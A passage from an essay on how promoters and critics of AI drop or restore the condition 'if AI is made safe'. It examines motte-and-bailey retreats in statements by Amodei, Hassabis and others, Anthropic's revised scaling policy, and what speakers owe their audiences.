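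The same essay calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's "great benefits". Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and disagrees. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he wants developers to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. Amodei worries more about authoritarian states getting ahead. Agreeing on the benefits wouldn't settle this dispute, because both men could want the cures equally and still disagree about how quickly safety research works and what China would do.

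Amodei has slowed down a little, so he evidently doesn't mean "as fast as we can" without limit. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic put off the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks. The company also won't use each such model for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days almost too inadequate for words. Amodei himself called the waiting period a small first step, and he has proposed a legally required one of 60 to 90 days. Even if each 14-day wait delayed progress by its full length, it would take 26 models to add about a year.

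## Falling back on the condition when challenged

Someone who opposes slowing AI down because it will cure disease may be asked what happens if developers build it badly. She can easily answer that of course the cures depend on safe AI. Few people would dispute that, but her argument against delay relied on the claim without that condition. If she then repeats the original argument to her next audience, she has deflected the objection without changing her argument.

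The philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named this kind of manoeuvre after a medieval castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, easy to defend but "dark and dank". The bailey is the pleasant land around it, protected only by a ditch. The owners live in the bailey, withdraw to the motte when attackers press them hard, and return when the attackers give up. In an argument, the bailey is the claim that a speaker wants to make but can barely defend, and the motte is one that she can defend easily but wouldn't otherwise bother with.

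Shackel was attacking postmodernist writers, and one of his examples comes from the row over a hoax paper in which the physicist Alan Sokal parodied their work. The literary theorist Stanley Fish replied that of course the world is real, and that people construct only the vocabularies they use to describe it. Hardly anyone would deny that. Shackel took the reply as a retreat from the much more exciting idea that people construct reality itself.

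Another of his examples is Michel Foucault, who made dramatic claims about truth and power but also defined "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaced "truth" with this definition in a passage of Foucault's and found that only ordinary remarks about institutions remained. The same test works on promises about AI. When a critic replaces "AI will save many lives" with "AI will save many lives if developers build it safely" in the argument from delay, the conclusion no longer follows. The critic can use this test to find out which version an argument depends on, whatever its author says she meant.

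Foucault changed the meaning of a word, whereas a speaker who falls back on a condition adds an "if". Shackel addressed this difference in a later post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, writing that people don't generally retreat by giving the same words a new meaning. He also objected to calling the motte-and-bailey a fallacy, because a fallacy is a bad argument and he had been describing a doctrine, which is a body of claims. The doctrine makes certain fallacies easy, though. The crudest is to offer the reasons for the modest claim as if they supported the bold one, as when someone shows that safe AI would cure disease and concludes that AI will cure disease.

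Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped popularize the idea, described it as a sequence of events in Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). A speaker makes a bold statement, and someone challenges it. The speaker retreats to an obvious statement and insists that this was the meaning all along. Once the argument ends, the speaker goes back to the bold statement. One of Alexander's examples is a quack who promises to cure cancer. When shown evidence that the treatment doesn't work, he talks about people's need for hope and the comfort of a placebo. Then he goes back to promising cures to patients who know less than his critics did.

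Some people predict a "singularity" with complete confidence because they define it as a time when technology is too different to imagine. Alexander complains that the rest of the time they use the word to mean an intelligence explosion, a specific scenario that needs a lot more evidence.

### A test in four parts

These accounts suggest a test that a critic can apply to dated statements:

1. A speaker makes a bold claim.
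2. Someone challenges it.
3. The same speaker answers by defending only a modest claim.
4. Later, the same speaker makes the bold claim again, without any new support for it.

Here the bold claim is unconditional and the modest one is conditional. An executive might tell a conference that AI will cure most diseases by 2036. When an interviewer asks her about the risk of a catastrophe, she replies that she was only talking about AI that developers build safely. The next week she repeats her original claim to investors without the condition. Her behavior meets all four parts of the test.

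People should give up claims they can't defend, and if she had kept the condition when she spoke to the investors, the interviewer's question would have achieved that. The fourth step turns a sensible retreat into a way of avoiding criticism, because the investors hear the claim as if nobody had ever objected to it. Critics can keep raising the same objection and getting the same reasonable answer without changing what most people hear.

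The words "without any new support" allow for a speaker who withdraws, finds better evidence and then repeats the bold claim. If the executive could show the investors that the safety problem had since been solved, she would be entitled to drop the "if".

The fourth step takes time, so nobody can apply the whole test on the day of the challenge. A critic who hears the executive answer the interviewer knows only that the executive has fallen back on the condition.

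The test is stricter than Shackel's own version because it requires the same speaker throughout. In his Oxford post, he considered the reply that one person had made the bold claim and another the modest one. He accepted this as a defence against the charge of fallacy, since a fallacy has to occur in a single argument. But he thought critics could still fault people who profess the same doctrine when some of them advance the bold claims "under the cover provided by others who defend the Motte".

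That may be fair to a school of thought with declared members, but it is harder to apply to people who are optimistic about AI. Marc Andreessen and Dario Amodei both expect great things from the technology, but Andreessen regards slowing it down as a form of murder and Amodei has called for slowing it down. Amodei's conditions can't be used to defend Andreessen's claims, because the two men disagree about what follows from the benefits. A company comes closer to being one speaker. Anthropic's chief executive makes bold claims about cures in a video, while the company's prospectus is cautious about them. If the company answered complaints about the video by pointing to the prospectus, it would be falling back, even though different people had written the two.

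### What the test should leave out

A speaker may leave the condition unstated because everyone present already takes it for granted. The philosopher David Lewis offered a way to think about such cases in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), where he compared a conversation to a game with a running score that includes which possibilities the speakers are ignoring. In one of his examples, an elected official in trouble says that he must either destroy the evidence or claim that he acted to stop Communism. Lewis replies that he could also put the public interest first. The official had been ignoring that option, but he can't keep ignoring it once Lewis has mentioned it.

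When safety researchers are discussing what to do after they succeed, one of them can reasonably say "AI will cure disease" to mean that safe AI will. If someone then asks about unsafe AI, the speaker has to state the condition or explain why she expects developers to meet it. The next audience won't have heard that question, and whether she can leave the condition out again depends on what that audience takes for granted.

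One way to check whether a condition was already understood is to ask whether listeners would be surprised to hear it. People usually leave a condition unsaid because they all expect it to hold. Investors know without being told that the cures depend on there being no nuclear war, but they might well be surprised to learn that the cures also depend on safety work nobody has done yet. When Anthropic's shares began to trade, Amodei himself said that the most difficult safety work was still to come.

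An honest correction looks the same as a retreat until the fourth step. A correction is clearest when the speaker admits that she overstated her claim, rather than insisting that she meant the modest version all along. But many people quietly improve their wording after a bad interview, and the test rightly doesn't count this as a retreat as long as they keep to the new wording. They may still have misdescribed what they said before, which is a smaller fault.

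Moving the goalposts means changing what counts as success. A forecaster does this if cancer is still common in 2036 and he explains that "relics of the past" only meant diseases that doctors can manage. He has abandoned the bold claim for good, since the deadline has passed, whereas a speaker who falls back on a condition wants to keep using it. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, an interview for TIME (Perrigo, 2025), Hassabis made a complaint of this kind about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI with all the cognitive abilities that people have, and he thought that others had weakened the definition, in some cases perhaps to raise money. His own test is whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew in the 1900s. A company that announced AGI after weakening the definition would be right by its own standard,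 without relying on any condition.

### Objections to the diagnosis

Shackel wrote that diagnosing a doctrine as a motte-and-bailey is "invariably fatal". This is too strong, because the diagnosis concerns how people defend a claim and doesn't show that the claim is false. AI could cure most diseases by 2036 even if everyone who predicted it backed down when questioned.

How easy a claim is to defend depends on who is defending it. A chief executive might retreat from a forecast about Alzheimer's because she can't answer a biologist's question, even though a biologist at her own company could have answered it. Shackel tends to describe the bold claim as an exciting falsehood and the fallback as a trivial truth, but nobody has labelled the claims during an argument, and people may confuse an obvious claim with a bold one in good faith.

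Most serious positions have a well-supported core with more speculative ideas around it. People explore a subject by going beyond what they can prove and retreating when an idea doesn't work out. A critic has grounds to object only when someone repeatedly moves between the core and the speculative ideas, a practice Shackel calls "systematic vacillation".

The most practical worry about the motte-and-bailey charge is that it is too easy to make. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander pairs it with the "weak man", in which a critic attacks a real but unrepresentative opponent. Someone using a motte-and-bailey defends a weak position by replacing it with a strong one, and a critic using a weak man makes the opposite swap in order to attack. So each side in a dispute can accuse the other. When an optimist says "I never claimed it would happen whatever we do", his critic will think he is retreating, and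 he will think the critic is picking on the silliest thing anyone has said. Alexander advises dropping the disputed labels and arguing about a specific claim.

Readers of his post illustrated this almost at once, in a quarrel of about four short comments. One asked how anybody measures degrees of wrongness, and another called this a "classic motte and bailey doctrine". The first reader protested that the second had reworded the question.

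In a reply below his post on Practical Ethics, Shackel says that one way of retreating to the motte is to complain that the critic is attributing something absurd to you. People can retreat this way, but someone whose critic really had attributed something absurd to them would make the same complaint. An outsider cannot tell the two cases apart without a record of the original claim, so the first part of the test has to be a quotation rather than an impression.

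Even with good records, a careless speaker could pass the test by luck. Suppose she gives 20 talks a year and forgets the condition in half of them, at random, and someone challenges her in June. She has an even chance of mentioning the condition in her answer. She almost certainly left it out at least once before June, and will almost certainly do so again afterwards. So about half of such speakers would pass.

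A difference in how often she states the condition to different audiences is a better sign. If she states it in nine out of ten answers to critics but in only two out of ten speeches to investors, forgetfulness doesn't explain the difference. The reason may still be innocent, since people give more detail when someone asks for it. Whether falling back on the condition is dishonest therefore depends on more than the order of the statements.

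### Hassabis on "radical abundance"

No speaker in the following exchanges passes all four parts. Hassabis comes closest, in his comments on whether everyone would share in the wealth AI creates.

In 2022 he told Perrigo that in a world of "radical abundance" there should be less room for inequality. He made the claim conditional on reaching abundance but gave no condition about how people would distribute it. In April 2025 Perrigo read the remark back to him and asked whether this wouldn't take a political revolution, since some people would still control the wealth and others might have lost their jobs.

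Hassabis admitted that he hadn't spent much time on the question, then defended the original idea. If AI helps to solve fusion or develop better batteries or superconductors, he said, energy should cost almost nothing. Cheap energy would let people desalinate as much water as they need, make rocket fuel from the sea and eventually mine asteroids. He thought much of what underlies capitalism would then stop applying.

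Perrigo answered that this didn't address inequality at all, because somebody would get rich from the asteroids and land would still be finite. Hassabis then conceded that people would probably still want power, and said "that has to be addressed politically". But he still argued that scarcity is a major source of inequality and that AI could remove it.

He retreated from claiming that abundance reduces inequality to claiming that it removes one cause of inequality. The retreat was small, and he had first tried to defend the bolder claim with an argument, which someone relying on the motte wouldn't need to do. He also conceded the point openly.

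Two months later, the magazine WIRED asked Hassabis about the future again. *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) quotes his forecast from that interview: "If everything goes well, then we should be in an era of radical abundance". He stated the condition before anyone challenged him, so this case fails the first part of the test. The interviewer objected that the Western world already has unbelievable abundance and doesn't distribute it fairly. According to the technology site Futurism, Hassabis admitted that people have been "not good at collaborating". His example was the destruction of natural habitats, which he blamed partly on people not wanting to make sacrifices.

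That answer makes the condition harder to meet. If "everything goes well" includes fair sharing, and people are bad at cooperating, then a listener has less reason to expect the golden era than before. The answer also makes the claim nearly trivial, since a world where everything goes well is bound to be good.

He was more specific with Perrigo in April. He said that AI would be the most beneficial technology ever invented "if it's done properly and responsibly", and later named the two problems people have to solve. They must keep dangerous uses away from bad actors while letting everyone else use the technology, and they must keep control of systems that act more and more on their own. He also wanted international standards for how developers build and deploy such systems. Perrigo had asked him for the best case and then for the worst, and he gave the conditions with the best case, not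 in reply to an accusation of hype.

By February 2026 the "if" no longer appeared, at least in the coverage. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Hassabis as predicting a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 or 15 years. This interview and the one with Perrigo ten months earlier suggest that he sometimes includes his condition and sometimes doesn't. A critic could present the later remark as a return to the bailey, but it is about scientific discovery, whereas his concession in April was about inequality, which the article doesn't report him discussing. He may also have stated a condition just before the sentence that Lichtenberg chose.

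The same conversation, transcribed in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), includes a shorter exchange about disease. The interviewer remarks that Hassabis's drug company, Isomorphic Labs, has the lofty goal of solving all disease, and asks how hard it is to get a drug to trial. Hassabis replies that a drug takes about ten years to reach the market, that only about 10 per cent succeed, and that his company's designs will "of course" have to go through human trials. Later he returns to "solve all disease" as an example of an ambitious goal that he likes to break into steps.

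The claims go from bold to modest and back to bold, but the interviewer was asking him for an explanation, not challenging him. And a company can aim to solve all disease without predicting that it will succeed, although listeners who often hear the phrase may stop distinguishing the goal from a forecast.

### Amodei, Altman and Andreessen

As reported, Amodei's roadshow does not meet the test for falling back on the condition. He said "if we do this right" before anyone had challenged him, in the same talk in which he predicted that major diseases would become relics of the past. The drug executives challenged him afterwards, and on 19 November he used softer words. Even if he was answering them, the fourth step is missing, because no report shows him repeating the prediction since. If he does repeat it without a condition or new evidence, the accusation will be much stronger.

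Three months before the roadshow, he had done the opposite of falling back, answering complaints about his gloomy public messages with a bold claim about curing most human disease. A speaker who faces complaints about gloom from some critics and hype from others may sound inconsistent without intending to deceive.

He has also brought up the risks himself while describing the benefits. In a clip that opens an episode of the World Economic Forum's podcast, *Radio Davos*, he says that AI "will help us cure cancer" and then, after two more benefits, that "there are these immense and grave risks". But he leaves open whether the help with cancer depends on avoiding those risks, so his claim is not conditional. If he answered a critic by saying that he had mentioned the risks, he would be claiming to have stated a condition that he had only hinted at.

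Altman's predictions, with and without an "if", come from his own published writing, so they can't show how he responds when somebody objects. The same is true of Andreessen's essays. Falling back on their stated conditions wouldn't do much to answer a worry about safety either, because Andreessen's condition is that people let AI save lives, and Altman's are continued progress and enough computing power.

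None of these speakers meets the test for a motte-and-bailey, but that doesn't show that the manoeuvre is rare. Interviewers seldom press a point more than once, as Perrigo did, and a speaker may repeat the bold claim months later to people who never saw the interview. The cases do suggest that critics should be slower to use the term, because in most of them the speaker either left out the condition or stated it without any pressure to do so, and neither is a motte-and-bailey.

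### The same slip in warnings

People who warn about AI can fall back on conditions too. A speaker who has trouble defending the bold claim that "AI will kill everyone" can say she meant AI built with current methods.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a condition in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book limits the claim further, to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding. They are less careful in their online answer about AI's benefits, where they remark that superintelligence would also kill the people who would die because of a delay. Taken alone, that remark covers every kind of superintelligence, however well its builders understand it. But they don't want humanity to give up on smarter minds forever, so they evidently mean superintelligence built in a hurry. They supplied the condition themselves, without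 being challenged, so this case fails the test for the same reason as the roadshow.

In his CNN interview in September 2026, Amodei gave up the unconditional probabilities he used to cite and said the risk depends on which path people take. He still held to this in his essay at the end of November. A listener may wish he had said how likely the right path is, but he hasn't gone back to unconditional probabilities when it suited him.

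Falling back on the condition usually weakens a warning less than it weakens a promise. "If developers build superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die" is enough to support a ban on building it with those methods, because the ban is meant to prevent the condition from coming true. The argument that delaying AI delays cures, by contrast, no longer works once the person making it admits that the cures depend on safety. People who warn therefore have less to gain from dropping the "if".

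A campaigner still has something to gain from leaving out the condition, because only the unconditional warning would support opposing all advanced AI forever. The conditional one allows that researchers might find better methods. If she argues for a permanent ban on the ground that AI will kill everyone, tells a critic that she meant only present methods, and then goes back to arguing for the permanent ban, she meets the test as clearly as the executive does with her investors.

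### Critics who leave out a stated condition

A critic can make the opposite mistake by dropping the "if" from a speaker's conditional claim and attacking the unconditional claim that remains. This is a straw man, because the speaker never made the unconditional claim. Alexander's weak man doesn't quite cover this case, because a critic who attacks a weak man is attacking something that a real person believes.

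Hassabis told WIRED that "if that all happens", there should be an era in which people travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy, and that he thought it would begin in 2030. Futurism's article about the interview leaves out both "if everything goes well" and "if that all happens". It instead introduces the forecast with the condition that developers reach AGI. That condition is narrower, because things could still go badly after AGI arrives.

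The article then argues that the forecast is physically impossible. Even a ship that left at once and flew at the speed of light couldn't reach the nearest star, more than four light years away, by 2030, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. The arithmetic is right, but Hassabis said the era would begin in 2030, not that anyone would have arrived by then.

Part of Futurism's criticism still applies to Hassabis's full statement. Burleigh reports that he thought AGI might be five to ten years away. If so, 2030 is about the earliest it could exist, and he was expecting people to start colonising the galaxy almost immediately afterwards. That forecast is wildly optimistic even with the "if".

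Press coverage sometimes drops a claim's qualifications before critics respond to it. In Burleigh's headline, Hassabis predicts that "we'll 'colonize the galaxy' in 2030", without the condition or the word "begin", though her article includes both. Lichtenberg reports that Hassabis believes drug discovery can become "1,000 times more efficient". In Fortune's transcript, Hassabis uses a similar phrase about searching for compounds by computer instead of in a laboratory, just before he says that the drugs will still need human trials. A critic who relied on the headline or the summary could accuse him of promising far more than he had. If he then pointed to his original words, he would seem to be retreating.

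## What speakers owe their audiences

A speaker who always leaves out the condition and never falls back on it will never meet the four-part test for a motte-and-bailey. She may still be treating her listeners badly. The case for a duty to state the condition rests on four premises:

1. People who hear that AI will cure disease, without the condition, often come away with a false belief, for instance that nothing in particular has to go right first.
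2. They act on that belief when they buy shares, vote or take a side on regulation.
3. The speaker can foresee this and could cheaply prevent it.
4. It is wrong to leave people with a false belief that they will act on, if you can foresee it and cheaply prevent it, even if you say nothing false.

The first premise doesn't hold for audiences that already assume the condition, such as a workshop of safety researchers. Speakers often can't tell how many of their listeners assume it, but stating it wastes only a few seconds for those who do, while omitting it may affect where the others put their savings.

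### When a prediction is proper

Hardly anyone knows what medicine will look like in ten years, so a rule that people should assert only what they know would forbid most forecasts. In *Iffy Predictions and Proper Expectations* (2014), Matthew Benton and John Turri instead propose, roughly, that a speaker should predict only what she has good enough grounds to expect.

Suppose an executive thinks AI has an even chance of being safe, with a 90 per cent chance of curing disease if it is safe and a 5 per cent chance if it isn't. Her overall probability that AI will cure disease is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.475. She can properly say "if AI is safe, it will cure disease", but "AI will cure disease" would misreport her view, because she puts the chance of that below half.

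A second executive agrees with the first about everything except safety, where she puts the chance of success at 95 per cent. Her overall probability is about 86 per cent, so she can sincerely predict the cures without an "if". But a listener who puts the chance of safe AI at 50 per cent should still end up at 47.5 per cent, and he can't work that out from her unconditional prediction because he doesn't know how much of her confidence depends on her view of safety. Even a sincere forecaster may therefore owe people the condition, so that they can see where they might disagree with her.

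### Misleading people without lying

The fourth premise is that misleading people is wrong even when every word is true. The philosopher Jennifer Saul defends a strong version of this idea in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). In one of her examples, a host wants to kill a guest who is allergic to peanuts, and cooks the meal in peanut oil. When the guest asks about peanuts, the host answers truthfully that he didn't put any in. Saul thinks his careful wording makes him no better than if he had lied.

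A speaker gets little credit for saying "AI could cure every disease" if she knows that her audience will take it as a forecast. The listeners draw the false conclusion themselves and may deserve some of the blame, but she chose her words knowing what they would conclude.

Unlike Saul's host, a speaker who forgets the condition doesn't mean to deceive, so her fault is smaller. How much smaller depends on what her listeners stand to lose. Saul also makes an exception for settings such as courtrooms, where the questioner's job is to notice evasive answers and press the witness. A professional investor at a roadshow is in a somewhat similar position, but a pensioner who sees a clip of the video online can't ask the chief executive anything.

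Kristen Intemann's account of hype helps identify when omitting the condition matters most. In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (2020), she defines hype as explicit or implicit exaggeration of the positive aspects of science that undermines the goals of communication in a particular context. "AI will cure cancer" may be harmless enthusiasm in a talk meant to interest schoolchildren in biology. When a legislature is debating whether to require safety tests, the same sentence exaggerates what the members have to judge, because the tests affect whether the condition is met.

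On her account, people who disagree about the purpose of a speech will disagree about whether it is hype. Investors watch a roadshow to decide whether to buy, so it is fairer to judge a chief executive's claim by that use, even if he says he only meant to inspire them.

### Being effective and being honest

In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider said that scientists owe the public the whole truth, with all the "ifs, ands, and buts". They also want to make the world better, he said, which requires catching people's attention with simple, dramatic statements. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist must find the right balance between being effective and being honest. He added, "I hope that means being both". Critics often quoted the passage without that last sentence, which made him seem to recommend dishonesty.

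Schneider advised backing up short, vivid statements with longer articles and books that contain the caveats. This works for details and minor doubts, but less well for a condition, because most people will never read the longer works, and the short statement makes a different claim without the "if".

Even a short format usually has room for a condition. "If we do this right" adds only five words to a claim about AI's benefits, and "safe AI" is one word longer than "AI". There may well not be room for every condition, including safety, capability, clinical trials and access to treatment. A speaker who has to choose should probably state the one that her audience is most likely to miss and best able to do something about.

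Stephen John, a philosopher of science, argues in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018) that openness can mislead laypeople who have a false picture of how science works. If they think good scientists never hesitate or disagree, an honest look at ordinary research may lead them to reject findings that deserve their trust. Similarly, someone who learns that AI's medical benefits depend on unfinished safety research might conclude that all talk of AI in medicine is fraudulent.

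John's argument is strongest when experts have already established a claim and openness would expose only the untidy way they reached it. Experts have not established that AI will end the major diseases within a decade, and most of the drug executives who commented on that forecast doubt it. The condition is also part of the speaker's claim, not a detail of how she arrived at it. John's warning applies to long lists of caveats, though. A reader who gives up halfway through 93 pages of risk factors may learn less about what the cures depend on than one who reads a single clear sentence.

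Some speakers defend unconditional promises on the grounds that hope motivates people to work. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that fear is not enough of a motivator and that "we need hope as well". He also thought that a concrete vision does more for discussion than "a highly hedged and abstract one". But he gave a concrete vision and still stated its condition, saying near the start that he was describing a world in which "everything goes right". Conditional claims can also give hope, as in Romer's example of the child who wants a treehouse and knows that somebody has to fetch the wood.

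A company might also worry that investors and recruits will go to a competitor that promises more. The experiments and press-release studies described earlier are somewhat reassuring, since caveats didn't seem to reduce interest. Even if a company did lose some business by being honest, that wouldn't justify leaving out the caveats, because the same reasoning would justify inventing results whenever a competitor had invented some. A safety-minded company can make a more serious argument, that if it loses, less careful developers will build the technology. Anthropic has made much the same argument about pausing.

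### Different speakers, different duties

The head of an AI company usually knows more than her audience about the state of safety research, can influence it, and makes money if people believe her promises. When she says that AI will bring benefits if it is made safe, she therefore also owes her audience an account of how likely that condition is to be met, what her company is doing to meet it, and what the company will do if it isn't met. She needn't give a precise probability, but she can at least say whether she thinks success is more likely than failure.

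An official speaks with public authority, and her government can often make safe AI more likely through testing rules or research funding. If she promises AI's benefits without saying that they depend on AI being safe, she leaves out her government's part in making it safe. When Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that AI was going to cure cancer, listeners could reasonably have asked what the administration was doing to make sure of it.

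Independent scientists have little control over whether the condition is met, and people trust them because they seem to have nothing to sell. They mainly owe the public a clear account of where their expertise ends. An oncologist can estimate how long a trial will take, but she has no special knowledge of whether developers will keep advanced AI under control. If she forecasts the cures anyway, she should say that she is assuming developers will succeed. She should also disclose any shares she holds in an AI company and any research money she receives from one.

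Campaigners may choose which facts to emphasise, because audiences expect them to take a side. But they shouldn't leave out a condition that would change what their supporters think they are backing. This applies both to campaigners raising money to stop AI and to those speaking for patients who want fewer restrictions on it.

The law sets separate and often narrower duties, mostly for companies that sell shares or products.

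### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, shows how hard it can be for a developer to say what happens if the condition fails. The company published the first version in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle behind the policy as "conditional, or if-then, commitments". If a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards, or pause if it couldn't do so in time.

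Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

| What a listener might ask | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that AI will be safe? | No overall estimate, but thresholds meant to show when risks rise | No overall probability, but a Risk Report every three to six months |
| What is the company doing about it? | Stricter safeguards at each level of capability, with the later levels largely undefined | Existing safeguards kept, plus public goals that are not binding |
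| What if the safeguards aren't ready? | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Delay in some situations that depend on competitors, but no general promise to pause |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists those situations. They concern only "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly leads its competitors, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. It doesn't promise to delay if it is in a close race with careless competitors.

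The company's main reason is that one developer can't make AI safe alone. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and it could no longer do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism.

Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter. Some of the safeguards that later models would need may be impossible for any single company to provide. A report Anthropic cites from the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

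Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason, which bears directly on honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to stop or slow down. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities. He doesn't believe the company's judgements were unreasonable, but he felt the pressure. Promising to stop if the risk is high therefore gives a developer a motive to find that it is low. One remedy would be to let outsiders make the finding. The new policy requires outside review of Risk Reports only in certain circumstances, and when Anthropic announced the policy, none of its models required such a review.

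Critics replied that people had relied on the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thanked the company for admitting the change before it broke the old rules, but said it had still broken important promises. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, who thought the old policy unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but wanted people to hold Anthropic accountable for making the promise. Habryka said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, who had himself tied up so that he couldn't give in to the sirens.

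The old pledge did contain a condition about competitors. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace it to a footnote. In the first version, it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle, but that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pledge and failed to correct it.

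Many people therefore understood Anthropic's promise to pause unless competitors raced ahead as an unconditional promise to pause. The condition got lost much as it does in claims about cures, but here some of the company's own staff repeated the promise without it. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression. thezvi draws the obvious lesson: "If your commitment is conditional on the actions of others, you should say that." Anthropic did state the condition in a footnote, but few readers would give a footnote much weight.

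It is hard to establish how much harm this did. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic claims that people made career decisions because of the pledge. Someone who appears to be Karnofsky replies that there is probably some truth in this, but that he is surprised how few specific examples anyone has given. In an earlier exchange, Evan Hubinger told a doubter that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". He now says he meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. That distinction would have mattered a great deal to someone deciding whether to work at the company.

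Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision but became more positive. They think admitting a constraint is better than keeping a pledge the company wouldn't follow. That seems right as a matter of honesty, and version 3.0 gives the public more information about what Anthropic is doing to make AI safe. But they also point out that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. A developer whose claim depends on a condition that other people must meet owes her audience an explanation of what she is doing to get them to meet it.

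The revision also affects how an audience should understand "if we do this right". A viewer of the November roadshow might assume that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't do this right, but in version 3.0 of the policy, the company promised to stop only in certain situations. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May, so the terms may have changed. thezvi nevertheless read the October prospectus as confirming that Anthropic would not slow down alone. In April, he had promised to admit publicly he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended and costly period. It is debatable whether November's training delay of at least six weeks counts.

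### Amodei's reasons for restraint

In 2024 Amodei explained why he and Anthropic had seldom talked about AI's benefits. He gave four reasons:

- Market forces would bring many of the benefits anyway, "unless the risks derail everything", while people's actions could greatly change the risks.
- AI companies that praise AI can sound like propagandists, or seem to be distracting people from its dangers.
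- Leaders who talk as if they will personally save the world are off-putting, and it is dangerous to see technological goals "in essentially religious terms".
- Talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes people take the whole subject less seriously.

The first of these is also a good reason to state the condition. If the benefits will largely follow once the risks are under control, audiences most need to hear about the risks. On the second, Amodei added that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", a finance expression for praising investments you own.

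He expected to keep talking mostly about risks, and in some ways he has. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay about them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing there that it is "deeply unclear" whether society's institutions have the maturity to handle such power. In September he called for the industry to slow down.

The November videos fit his earlier reasons less well. A roadshow directly promotes the speaker's financial interests, since its purpose is to sell shares in his company. The phrase "an age of miracles" is also hard to reconcile with his dislike of religious language, although people do call ordinary inventions miracles. He seems to have been aware of how he sounded. In the second video, which Torres transcribed, he says of a world without these diseases, "It sounds starry-eyed. It sounds crazy. I really do believe it."

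He believes what he said, so he wasn't lying, but his worry in 2024 was about how a company's praise of AI comes across, which doesn't depend on whether the speaker is sincere. A fair defence is that a company selling shares has to explain why they might be valuable, and Anthropic could hardly do that without mentioning medicine. But it could have stated the condition when it mentioned the cures.

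Torres also accuses Amodei of talking about disease to hide a wish to make humanity posthuman. Torres's evidence is a passage in the 2024 essay in which Amodei expects people to gain full control over their weight, appearance and reproduction. But Amodei published that passage under his own name, and someone who wants cancer cured can judge the forecast without knowing his views on appearance. Leaving out the condition is more serious, because the condition affects whether the cures will come at all.

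### The stem-cell scientists' rules

Stem-cell researchers have written rules for this kind of promise. For years, the public saw them as the people who would soon cure paralysis, diabetes and Parkinson's disease. In 2016 their professional body, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), added a section on public communication to its guidelines, and it kept the section in the 2021 update.

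Under the guidelines, researchers should give an accurate and balanced account of their field, and work with press officers on material that doesn't play down risks and uncertainties. Forecasts of how soon a treatment will reach patients, how likely regulators are to approve it or what it might be worth to the economy must be "accurate, circumspect, and restrained". Researchers who describe a clinical trial shouldn't play up a promising secondary result if the main one was disappointing.

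"Relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" would be hard to defend under the ISSCR's rule about forecasts. The rule doesn't require an explicit "if", but a scientist would struggle to be circumspect about a date without mentioning what it depends on. The ISSCR's rules also sensibly cover institutions and sponsors as well as scientists, since the British press-release studies suggest that much of the exaggeration in the news starts with institutions.

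Little is known about whether the guidelines have changed what scientists tell the public. *Stem Cell Hype* (2015), Kalina Kamenova and Timothy Caulfield's study of newspaper coverage from 2010 to 2013, provides a useful baseline. Most of the articles that gave a timeline for treatments put it at five to ten years or sooner. To credit the guidelines with an improvement, researchers would have to repeat the count on later coverage and compare it with coverage of a field that had no such guidelines. Otherwise they couldn't tell the effect of the guidelines from that of growing disappointment with the treatments.

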